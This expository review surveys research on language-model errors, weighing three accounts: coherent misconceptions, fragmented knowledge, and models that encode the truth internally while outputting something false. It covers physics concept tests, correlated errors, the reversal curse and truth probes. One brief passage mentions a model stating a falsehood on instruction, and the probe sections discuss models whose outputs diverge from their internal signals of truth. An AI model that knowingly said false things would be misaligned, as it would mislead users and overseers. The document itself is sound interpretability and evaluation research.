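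The researchers submitted a picture of each item 30 times to each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Every submission was a separate conversation. They prompted the model to describe the picture, then reason about the physics, then choose an answer. They coded all 1,890 responses, including the correct ones, for whether the description was right, whether the physics was right and whether the answer followed from the reasoning. Two coders agreed on 538 of 540 decisions in a sample of 180 difficult responses, and one of them then coded the remaining responses.

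For comparison, the researchers had results from 267 first-year physics students in Trento, who took the test in Italian after a course on the subject.

| Who answered | Average score | Items always correct | Items correct less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73.3% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 84.9% | 11 | 2 |
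| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 85.9% | 11 | 2 |
| Students | 61.5% | – | – |

The Gemini models had reasoning switched on, so the lower GPT-5.2 rows are the fairer comparison. The coded responses come from GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, because OpenAI's system let the researchers fix the randomness of the answers only in that mode.

When the models failed, they usually settled on one wrong option. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer in all 30 attempts at one item and in 93% of attempts at another. Students' wrong answers were more spread out. Tufino and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy,

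H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of responses that went to option i. H is zero when every response is the same. Across the 21 items, each model's answers were significantly more concentrated than the students'.

This is weaker evidence of a settled idea than it seems. H is also zero when a model is right every time, so a high score on the test lowers the average entropy whatever the errors look like. The study also compared one model answering 30 times with 267 students answering once each. Each student may have had a firm opinion, even though they disagreed with one another. Testing whether a student is less settled than a model would require asking the same student repeatedly.

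The written responses further weaken the case for coherence. GPT-5.2 failed all 30 attempts at an item that asks how fast a drone moves as seen from a boat when the drone flies at right angles to the boat's course. If the drone's speed is d and the boat's is b, the answer is √(d² + b²), which is always more than d. GPT-5.2 answered that one could not tell without numbers. It applied the physics correctly, but in every attempt it misdescribed the drone as flying partly along the boat's course. Its answer would have been right for that arrangement. About 84% of the students answered this item correctly.

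Most of the other failures also began with a misread drawing, and every error by Gemini 3 Flash did. Another came from a single term. An item about a reference frame fixed to a moving body used the word "comoving", and GPT-5.2 answered correctly once in 30 attempts. When the researchers wrote "attached" instead, it was right 80% of the time. It had often taken "comoving" to mean that the frame matched the body's velocity only for an instant. (The averages in the table use the second wording.)

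A few errors did concern physics. One item was about how a pendulum on a rigid rod moves during free fall. It moves in a circle at constant speed, and GPT-5.2 gave that answer in 60% of its attempts. In the rest, it argued that the circular motion could not last, predicted a straight line, and chose a parabola as the closest option. With reasoning switched on, it was right every time. On an item about orbits, its score rose from 43% to 97% with medium reasoning. If GPT-5.2 had held a firm false idea about these situations, one would expect it to apply the idea more thoroughly when it reasoned for longer, but it mostly stopped making these errors. Longer reasoning did not help with the drone item, because the model still misread the picture.

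The errors also differed from the students'. On six items, GPT-5.2 gave its most common wrong answer at least 40% of the time, but that answer was never the students' most common wrong answer. Tufino and colleagues conclude that the models' errors and the students' misconceptions have different origins. They advise against using individual matches between the two to infer how models work, since the students answered in a different language and under different conditions.

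### Errors that models share

All three models had the same most common wrong answer on the drone item, although a third of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers were a different option. Larger studies have found that such agreement is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of test results to calculate how often each pair of models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

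| Collection | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Chance here means each model chooses at random among the wrong options, and the HuggingFace figure is lower because most of its questions have ten options. Models from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2.2 points more often on HELM. A shared architecture, which Kim and colleagues could check only on HuggingFace, added 7.6 points. But more accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure takes the models' probabilities into account.

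The best evidence for coherence is that different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that models that failed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and explicitly calls these errors shared misconceptions. As models improve, they presumably lose their scattered mistakes first, leaving errors with a systematic cause.

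However, when one wrong option is especially popular, models can agree often without any further link between them. Suppose 90% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option and 5% choose each of the other two. Two of these models picked at random will agree 0.9² + 2 × 0.05² ≈ 82% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with the choices that other models make on the same question. This adjustment shows which pairs are unusually alike, but it doesn't explain why so many models choose the same wrong option. A widespread misconception is one possible reason.

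Models can also give the same wrong answer because they share a habit of answering rather than a misconception. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six problems on which four models unanimously gave an answer that the key marked wrong, and classes four of the six problems as genuine shared errors. In one problem, the disagreement was about units: the models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. In another, all four models identified the right chemical product but left out details of its three-dimensional structure.

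Shared training text could also explain why different models make similar errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that models from four families, when asked about 300 writing systems, deviated from the expected rates in nearly the same directions and by similar amounts. It attributes this to the web text they all learned from. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests causes including overlapping training text, similar post-training and similar architecture.

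Errors from a common source can still be coherent. Students who learn from the same bad textbook may come away with a whole wrong theory or only a few wrong sentences. Either way, they would give the same wrong answers on a test, so agreement between models may indicate where an error came from without showing whether it is part of a wider misconception.

### Confident errors that persist

If an error is part of a settled false belief, the model should be confident in it and slow to give it up. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used the psychiatric term "delusion" for any wrong answer in which a model is more confident than it is, on average, in its correct answers. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer, the agreement among repeated answers, the probability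 the model assigns to the answer being true, and the confidence it states in words.

The share of errors classed as delusions depends heavily on the measure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 28.8% of a set of trivia questions wrongly. The share of these errors classed as delusions was 20% when measured by agreement between repeated answers, but 69% when measured by one version of stated confidence. Combining the first three measures gave 17%, compared with 44% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which made fewer errors overall. An error that is firmly held by one measure but not another is a doubtful case of belief in the operational sense, which requires one state to predict the model's behaviour across many tasks.

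Delusions lasted longer than other errors. When the researchers invited the models to decline questions they could not answer, the models declined less often where they had delusions. This was still true after the researchers trained the models further, with wrong answers replaced by "I don't know". The models also kept delusional answers more often when asked to reconsider. These results show that some errors are more than momentary guesses, though they are partly unsurprising, because any useful measure of confidence should predict whether a model will change its answer.

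Xu and colleagues then looked for the cause by training models on facts about invented entities, where earlier knowledge could not interfere. False training answers produced more delusions when they all pointed to the same wrong answer than when they were scattered. Some delusions appeared even when every training answer was correct. For each of these, the training data contained an average of 27 similarly worded questions with the same answer as the delusion. When the researchers removed the most similar questions and trained again, delusions fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers.

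In these cases, the model carried over an answer from questions that looked similar. That can make an error firm and repeatable, but the questions are linked only by resemblance, the weakest kind of relational structure. The model had no false theory of the invented entities to support the answer.

A model's confidence in a wrong answer is also a fairly poor guide to whether other models will accept it. Xu and colleagues had three other models check each answer and kept only the answers that all three accepted. This removed 84% of Llama-3.1-8B's delusions, or high-confidence errors, though the check was strict and also removed more than half of its correct answers.

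In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right*, Ding (2026) studied repetition on a larger scale. Fifty-three people from a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and collected 50 answers per question from OpenAI models. On difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong. For 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for every person who asked, so these errors did not depend on one person's prompt. But when Ding shuffled the answer options, part of the apparent confidence turned out to come from their position. A model can therefore repeat a wrong answer because of where it appears in the list, without having a misconception about the subject.

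### Whether related errors occur together

Evidence that a model holds a coherent misconception has to come from more than one question. The smallest test uses two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model with a coherent misconception accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on such pairs and examined the false claims that two models both accepted. In 71% to 98% of these cases, depending on the data, both models also accepted the true claim.

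Much of this came from a general tendency to answer yes. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for it, the figure was 30% to 78%. A substantial part of the shared error was therefore self-contradiction rather than a coherent misconception. Some of the remaining errors are consistent, and Gorbett and colleagues say that shared errors may reflect either real misconceptions or how familiar the text sounds.

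Ali (2026) tested a broader prediction in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*. If a model lacks some piece of knowledge, it should fail every question that requires it, so across many models, results on those questions should tend to be correlated. A shared misconception would have a similar effect. Ali gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions from many subjects and looked for groups of questions whose results were more correlated than the models' overall ability could explain.

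One large group did appear, but its questions had nothing in common except the letter of the correct answer. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies, so its replies looked like knowledge whenever A was correct. When Ali moved the options to new letters, the pattern still depended on the letter of the correct answer rather than on the question.

Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the answer in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with fixed preferences for the letters has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. Only a marginal pattern remained, and it depended on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

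This is evidence against large blocks of connected errors, but not against small ones. In simulations where a second ability affected 125 science and mathematics questions, Ali's test detected it over 90% of the time when it was as strong as overall skill, but only about a fifth of the time when it was half as strong. The test would probably have missed a false theory of motion that affected a dozen questions about thrown and sliding objects.

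## The case that model errors come from fragments

diSessa's account of students may also fit language models. On that view, a model states a falsehood when a question triggers the wrong fragment, and it need not have a wrong picture of the subject.

### The comparison with knowledge in pieces

*Large Language Models and Knowledge in Pieces as Epistemological Laboratories* (Girani, 2026), a theoretical master's thesis in physics from the University of Bologna, compares language models with diSessa's theory part by part. It reports no new data.

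Girani begins by comparing tokens and p-prims, which are both small elements. Tokens are the words or parts of words that a language model divides text into, and "p-prim" is diSessa's term for a basic explanatory idea. A token has no settled meaning on its own, and the network works out its meaning from the tokens around it. Similarly, a p-prim affects a person's reasoning only when a situation activates it.

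Context also determines which elements become active. Girani's example is J, a student in a 1998 study by diSessa and Bruce Sherin. Asked about a ball thrown upward, J answered correctly that gravity alone acts on it throughout its flight. When the interviewer drew attention to the highest point, without supplying any new physics, J added a second force, which came from the hand and ran out at the top. diSessa explains such switches by how readily a situation activates an idea and how well that idea persists once other ideas become active. Girani compares this with attention, the mechanism by which a language model calculates how much each token should affect the others. Changing the question changes those weights, which changes the answer.

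The last parallel is order without explicit rules. Nobody programs a language model with rules for writing a coherent paragraph, and no single part of the network is responsible for the paragraph's coherence. Vosniadou and other critics doubt that small pieces can account for stable, orderly reasoning in students. Girani thinks language models make diSessa's answer that they can more plausible, because the models show that a system can produce coherent results without starting from a general theory, though they don't show that people work this way.

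Girani also describes large differences between people and language models. People get p-prims from physical experience, while a language model processes text, images or other data. DiSessa sees a student's error as a reasonable idea applied in the wrong situation, but Girani argues that a model's hallucination shows only the gap between plausible text and reliable knowledge.

This last contrast is too sharp. It fits the invented birthdays, but when ChatGPT had the rocket travel in a circle, it applied sound physics to the wrong situation. Comparing tokens with p-prims is also imprecise, since a token is a unit of text and a p-prim is a unit of explanation. A closer counterpart to a p-prim would be a learned rule that particular cues trigger. Researchers have found such rules by examining how models do arithmetic.

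### Small rules that add up to arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. To find which parts of the network produced the answer to problems such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced the activity of one part with its activity during a different problem and measured how much the answer changed.

About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce the correct answer. Most of them responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind.

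None of these neurons has to calculate 158 by itself. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours numbers ending in 8. Both favour 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule can pick out the right one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules combine in no particular order.

These rules closely match the definition of fragments, but together they produce regular and mostly correct answers. Unrelated rules could also produce the same wrong answer every time, so a persistent error need not come from a coherent misconception.

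The models in this study had to answer immediately, and the numbers went no higher than 1,000. Current models usually write out the steps of a long calculation or run a program, which makes the answer depend much less on such rules.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

If a model's knowledge is fragmented, it might explain an idea correctly when asked but fail to use it when a task requires it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested for this pattern.

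Exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of systematic ways. A teacher can't check every use a student might make of a concept, but a few well-chosen questions can reveal a mistake. For example, someone who thinks the second line of a haiku has eight syllables will define the form wrongly and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation f of a concept classes every possible example x as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

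f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

This may not hold for a model, which may interpret concepts in ways that no person does. If a model answers the whole keystone correctly but gets other examples wrong, it has what the researchers call potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

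The researchers used definitions as the keystone and chose 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological biases. Seven models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Each model then did three tasks with the concepts it had defined correctly: judging whether an example fitted the concept, writing an example that met extra conditions, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit.

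A separate test measured incoherence. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a new conversation whether the text was an example. The researchers counted how often the judgement contradicted what the model was meant to write. They doubled the error rates for the yes-or-no tasks so that random guessing would score 1. The table gives the undoubled percentages.

| Model | Wrong when judging | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Contradicted itself |
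|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 43% | 36% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 7% |

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet support this, but DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself and still misapplied concepts about as often as the others. DeepSeek-R1 may have a consistent but slightly wrong idea of the concept, a possibility the researchers also raise. Or it may have rarely contradicted itself because it wrote typical examples that were easy to judge correctly later.

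Some of the failures may also have little to do with the concepts. In game theory, the writing task could require a payoff table with no repeated numbers, so a model that understood the concept could still fail by repeating one. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of these writing tasks but fewer than one in five of those on psychological biases. In the judging task on biases, the correct answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists about a Reddit post, and a reasonable reader might disagree with it.

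A second procedure is automated and needs no outside judges. After answering a benchmark question correctly, a model wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. For example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but rejected this answer when grading it. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had each model put a subtle mistake into an answer and checked whether it noticed the mistake. Across nine models, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But some failures may come from having to plant mistakes, because a model that does this badly can fail even if it understands the concept.

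One reply is that people also define concepts better than they apply them. Most of the students Clement tested drew the wrong forces on a coin, even after a mechanics course. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the tasks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and models on everyday cause-and-effect problems in which changing one word changed the right answer. Similar changes led both to make mistakes. On 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, a small model from Google agreed with individual participants as well as they agreed with one another. The problems did not test definitions, but the results make it harder to argue that only machines reason inconsistently.

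The reply doesn't count against fragments, however, since diSessa holds that people's knowledge is fragmented too.

The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, describes the understanding models show in use as real but uneven and still tied to the statistics of their training text.

### A model of orbits without a law of gravity

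Mechanics allows a stricter test because a few laws connect the answers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the same type of network as a language model, to predict the positions of planets instead of words. After training on ten million simulated solar systems, it predicted orbits in new ones almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation it accounted for) above 0.9999.

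Good predictions do not show that the model had learned Newton's mechanics. Johannes Kepler described orbits accurately as ellipses before Newton explained them with a law of gravity. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits, so Vafa and colleagues examined what the model did with new tasks. They wanted to find its inductive bias, meaning the kind of pattern it tends to infer when a small amount of data leaves several possibilities open. Their procedure, the inductive-bias probe, has five steps:

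1. Choose a theory and identify the state, which is everything that determines what happens next according to that theory. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small sets of examples in which the right answer depends only on the state. Vafa and colleagues created 100 sets of 100 examples.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each set.
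4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their predictions.
5. Check whether the predictions follow the state, so that inputs in the same state receive the same prediction and inputs in different states usually do not.

The probe does not grade the predictions as right or wrong, because a small set of examples allows more than one reasonable generalisation. When there are only a few possible states and each answer is 0 or 1, the result comes down to two quantities:

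R = P[m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Here φ(x) is the state of input x, m(x) is the prediction of one trained copy, and P is the probability over all copies and pairs of inputs. R measures how consistently the model makes the same prediction for inputs that share a state, and D measures how well its predictions distinguish different states. Both are necessary because a model that always made the same prediction would have a perfect R but a D of zero.

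Because orbits vary continuously, the researchers instead compared the model's predictions for them with those of a program that had access to the true state. The model did poorly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

The researchers then trained the model to predict the strength of the sun's pull on a planet, which in Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For each of five samples of the predictions, they had a program search for the formula that fitted best. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to predictions based on the true state.

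Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on piecemeal rules instead of one law. The experiment clearly shows that the model's force predictions did not follow Newton's law. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model used a different law for each sample, because a single trained model made all the predictions. If those predictions were just inaccurate, the search for a formula to fit them could also have produced a different strange formula each time.

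The team found a similar pattern in Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces. A transformer trained on millions of games nearly always chose legal moves, but in the probe it was no better than an untrained copy at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. Yet when the researchers trained it to predict which colour had more pieces, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained copy. So it had learned something useful about the board, even if it did not represent each position in full.

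Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with orbits to the way Vafa's team had set up the model. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model started with no information about which positions were close together, and it never fully learned this. Liu and colleagues gave their models continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make them more robust. A model given the last 100 positions then learned Kepler's approach, and probes could recover the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly. A model given only two positions instead encoded Newton's force almost perfectly.

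A model may therefore fail a test for Newton's theory because it has a different coherent theory, such as Kepler's, rather than fragmented knowledge. However, Liu and colleagues used simpler simulations, and their probes show only that the information is present in the model, whereas Vafa's procedure tests whether the model would use it for a new task.

A more general objection is that small models trained only on orbits may not represent large language models, which have read textbooks that explain gravity. Vafa and colleagues tried a smaller experiment on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the instructions called the force values "outcomes" and did not mention force, so the models first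 had to recognise what the values were. The result is evidence that a model may not use a law that applies, but it is weak evidence about whether the model's knowledge of gravity is connected when someone asks about gravity by name. The researchers did not run the full probe on these models, and newer models have since replaced all three.

### Facts that work in one direction

Even a single fact can show whether knowledge is connected. Anyone who knows that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong et al., 2023) reported that language models often could not reverse a fact in this way.

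"The Reversal Curse" trained versions of GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. When the name had always come before the description in training, the largest model gave the right description for half of the names, but it never gave the right name for a description. It assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random one. When the description had always come first, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of the descriptions and the right description for 0.1% of the names.

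Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity when given the parent in only 33%. Models easily reversed a fact when it was in the prompt, so they were able to draw the inference. But training on a fact in one direction had not made it available in the other.

Later models do much better on reversed questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the name of the club where the band Oasis played its first gig. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when it reversed that order. Reasoning before answering reduced this gap from nine percentage points to two. In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder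 than direct ones.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and have trouble only with recall. But the multiple-choice results allow another explanation. Once a model sees "Oasis" among the options, it can recall where Oasis first played and compare the answer with the question, so it needs only the direction it learned. A model that reasons first could do the same by thinking of several bands and checking each one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) give this explanation some support in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They found that models trained with methods that reduce the reversal problem still seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. A model can therefore answer correctly in both directions without having one connected fact.

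The study by Calderon and colleagues also shows how much recall depends on context. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the part of the Wikipedia article that led up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But when the models answered ordinary questions without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The standard for recall was stricter, since it required correct answers to four questions, while one success was enough to count a fact as stored. Still, the models could supply many facts in one setting but not the other, as the fragment view predicts.

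Wording affected recall less than one might expect from that view. Calderon and colleagues made 104 statistical comparisons between questions close to the Wikipedia text and more natural versions, and found no significant difference. Direction and familiarity did affect recall of these simple facts.

### Several consistent bodies of belief

The philosopher David Lewis described a possibility between one connected picture and many small pieces in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These three beliefs cannot all be true. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement, but Lewis did not believe everything.

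Lewis explained the inconsistency by saying that his beliefs fell into separate groups, each consistent in itself, which guided him on different occasions. One group contained his belief about the street's direction, another contained his belief about the railway's, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Neither group contained all three beliefs. When Lewis noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

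Lewis called these bodies of belief "fragments", but they can be much larger than a p-prim or an arithmetic rule, so "compartments" is a clearer name. A language model might have one compartment for everyday talk about motion and another for textbook physics. It would then give the impetus account of a thrown ball in casual conversation and Newton's account in a physics problem, and its answers within each setting would fit together. Training on many kinds of text makes this plausible, and GPT-3's answers about vampires and robots may have come from such compartments.

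The three views predict different patterns of error. A model with a coherent misconception about force should make the same error in everyday and textbook settings. If its knowledge is compartmentalized, its answers should agree within each setting and differ between them. If it has only small fragments of knowledge, it may contradict itself even within one setting, as J did when the interviewer mentioned the top of the throw.

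This intermediate view can become unfalsifiable, because someone could explain any contradiction by adding another compartment. A compartment that covered only one question would be no different from a small fragment. To test the view, a researcher would have to predict which cues switch the model from one compartment to another, then ask many related questions on each side of the boundary. Evidence that some strong models act on one belief across different tasks would count against very small compartments, but not against a few large ones.

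Lewis also differs from a language model in that he corrected his beliefs once he noticed the conflict, and kept the correction. A model can combine two facts when both are in its prompt, as Berglund and colleagues found with reversed facts, but this does not change what it has stored. Unless a developer trains it further or gives it a record of the exchange, it will start its next conversation with the same separate bodies of belief.

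## The case that models register the truth and say something else

A model may also give a false answer even though its internal activity contains information that would pick out the right one. Mythos 5.1 clearly did this when it was instructed to answer falsely about the moon landing. The disputed cases are harder to recognise, because nobody asked for a falsehood and nothing in the model's text reveals the truth. Researchers therefore look for the right answer in the activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes text.

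### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a probe that predicts whether a statement is true. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, each layer represents each token with 2,304 numbers. A linear probe gives every number a weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

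Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training produced the weights 1.5 and −1 and the constant −0.5. If "Riga is in Latvia" gives the activations 2 and 0.5, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p is about 0.88. If "Riga is in Estonia" gives 0.5 and 1.5, the sum is −1.25, and p is about 0.22.

To find the probe's weights, a researcher runs the model on statements labeled true or false, records the activations (usually at the last token), and adjusts w and b until true statements score high and false ones low. The model itself does not change. The training set can be small. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which applies probes to claims that researchers have implanted in a model, used 200 statements that assign real things to categories.

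The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high AUC shows that the activations contain something that separates true statements from false ones, but not that this something is truth or that the model uses it when it answers. To test whether the model uses it, researchers push the activations along the truth direction and check whether the output changes.

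Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a truth direction without any labels. Their method answers each question both "Yes" and "No" and has a probe assign each resulting statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. It then chooses the weights that minimise the average of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its opposite. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) concluded that large enough models represent the truth of simple statements along a line. They also proposed an easier way to find the line's direction, which is to subtract the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones.

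Probes tested on statements that researchers supply can show whether a model distinguishes truth from falsehood when it reads. To explain the model's errors, the probes must also work on its own answers.

### Sorting errors by repeated sampling

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) trained probes on the answers of four open models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The signal of whether an answer was correct was clearest at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token to those words raised the AUC for the instruction-tuned Mistral model from 0.71 to 0.85.

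Part of this signal may be plain uncertainty. For the base version of Mistral, the lowest probability the model gave to any token of its answer reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the probe.

To classify the models' errors, Orgad and colleagues asked each trivia question 30 times and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the instruction-tuned Mistral model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once. Asked which letter appears in no US state's name, it gave Q, the right answer, and X equally often. Asked who wrote the novel "The Kill List", it named Frederick Forsyth, the right answer, only once and also named about twenty other people.

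They then had the probe choose among the 30 answers. The table compares the accuracy of the probe's choices with that of the most frequent answer and that of the model's default answer, which comes from taking the most probable token at each step.

| Pattern in 30 answers | Default answer | Most frequent answer | Probe's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right, with occasional errors | 88% | 99% | 89% |
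| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right answer at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| Same wrong answer at least half the time, right answer never | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right and wrong answers compete at similar rates | 32% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right answer at least once | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| All trivia questions | 63% | 67% | 71% |

The second row matters most for the dispute because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer appears to have a settled misconception. Yet in about half of these cases, the probe picked the right answer from the model's 30 answers, compared with 15% for a random choice. When asked who became famous for extravagant hats after the film "Down Argentina Way", for example, the model answered Betty Grable 27 times and Carmen Miranda once, and the probe correctly chose Miranda. Repetition is therefore weak evidence of a misconception,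 even when the wording stays the same.

We can't infer anything about what the model represents from the zeros in the third row, because the probe could only choose from answers the model had given. The errors in that row are also the most entrenched, so the method leaves out the cases where a misconception is most likely.

Another of the team's results points the other way. They trained probes to predict the error pattern from a single answer. Across the four models, these probes recognised questions with scattered answers well (AUC 0.84 to 0.90) but consistent errors poorly (0.59 to 0.67). The activations therefore show that a model is guessing much more clearly than they show that it is about to repeat a mistake.

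### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, closed the gap in the third row by adding the right answer to the list whenever the model had not produced it. They also gave a definition of knowledge that does not depend on a single response. For a question q, they pair every right answer a with every plausible wrong answer ã and calculate

K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(q, a) > S(q, ã)]

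Here Ω is the set of pairs, S is a method of scoring answers using the model, and the bracket equals 1 if the right answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. K is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly.

The result depends on S. External scores use only output probabilities. They measure how likely the model is to write the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, or to say "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can use activations, and here a linear probe produced it. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

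One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B generated or was given two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them put the right answer higher in three pairs, because the model strongly favoured BMW. Asking the model whether each answer was true put the right one higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

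Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. In all three models they tested, the probe ranked more pairs correctly than the best external score did. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the right answer first in about one in six of these cases (9% of all questions), so some of the most entrenched errors coexist with information that favours the truth. In most of these cases, though, the probe also ranked a wrong answer first.

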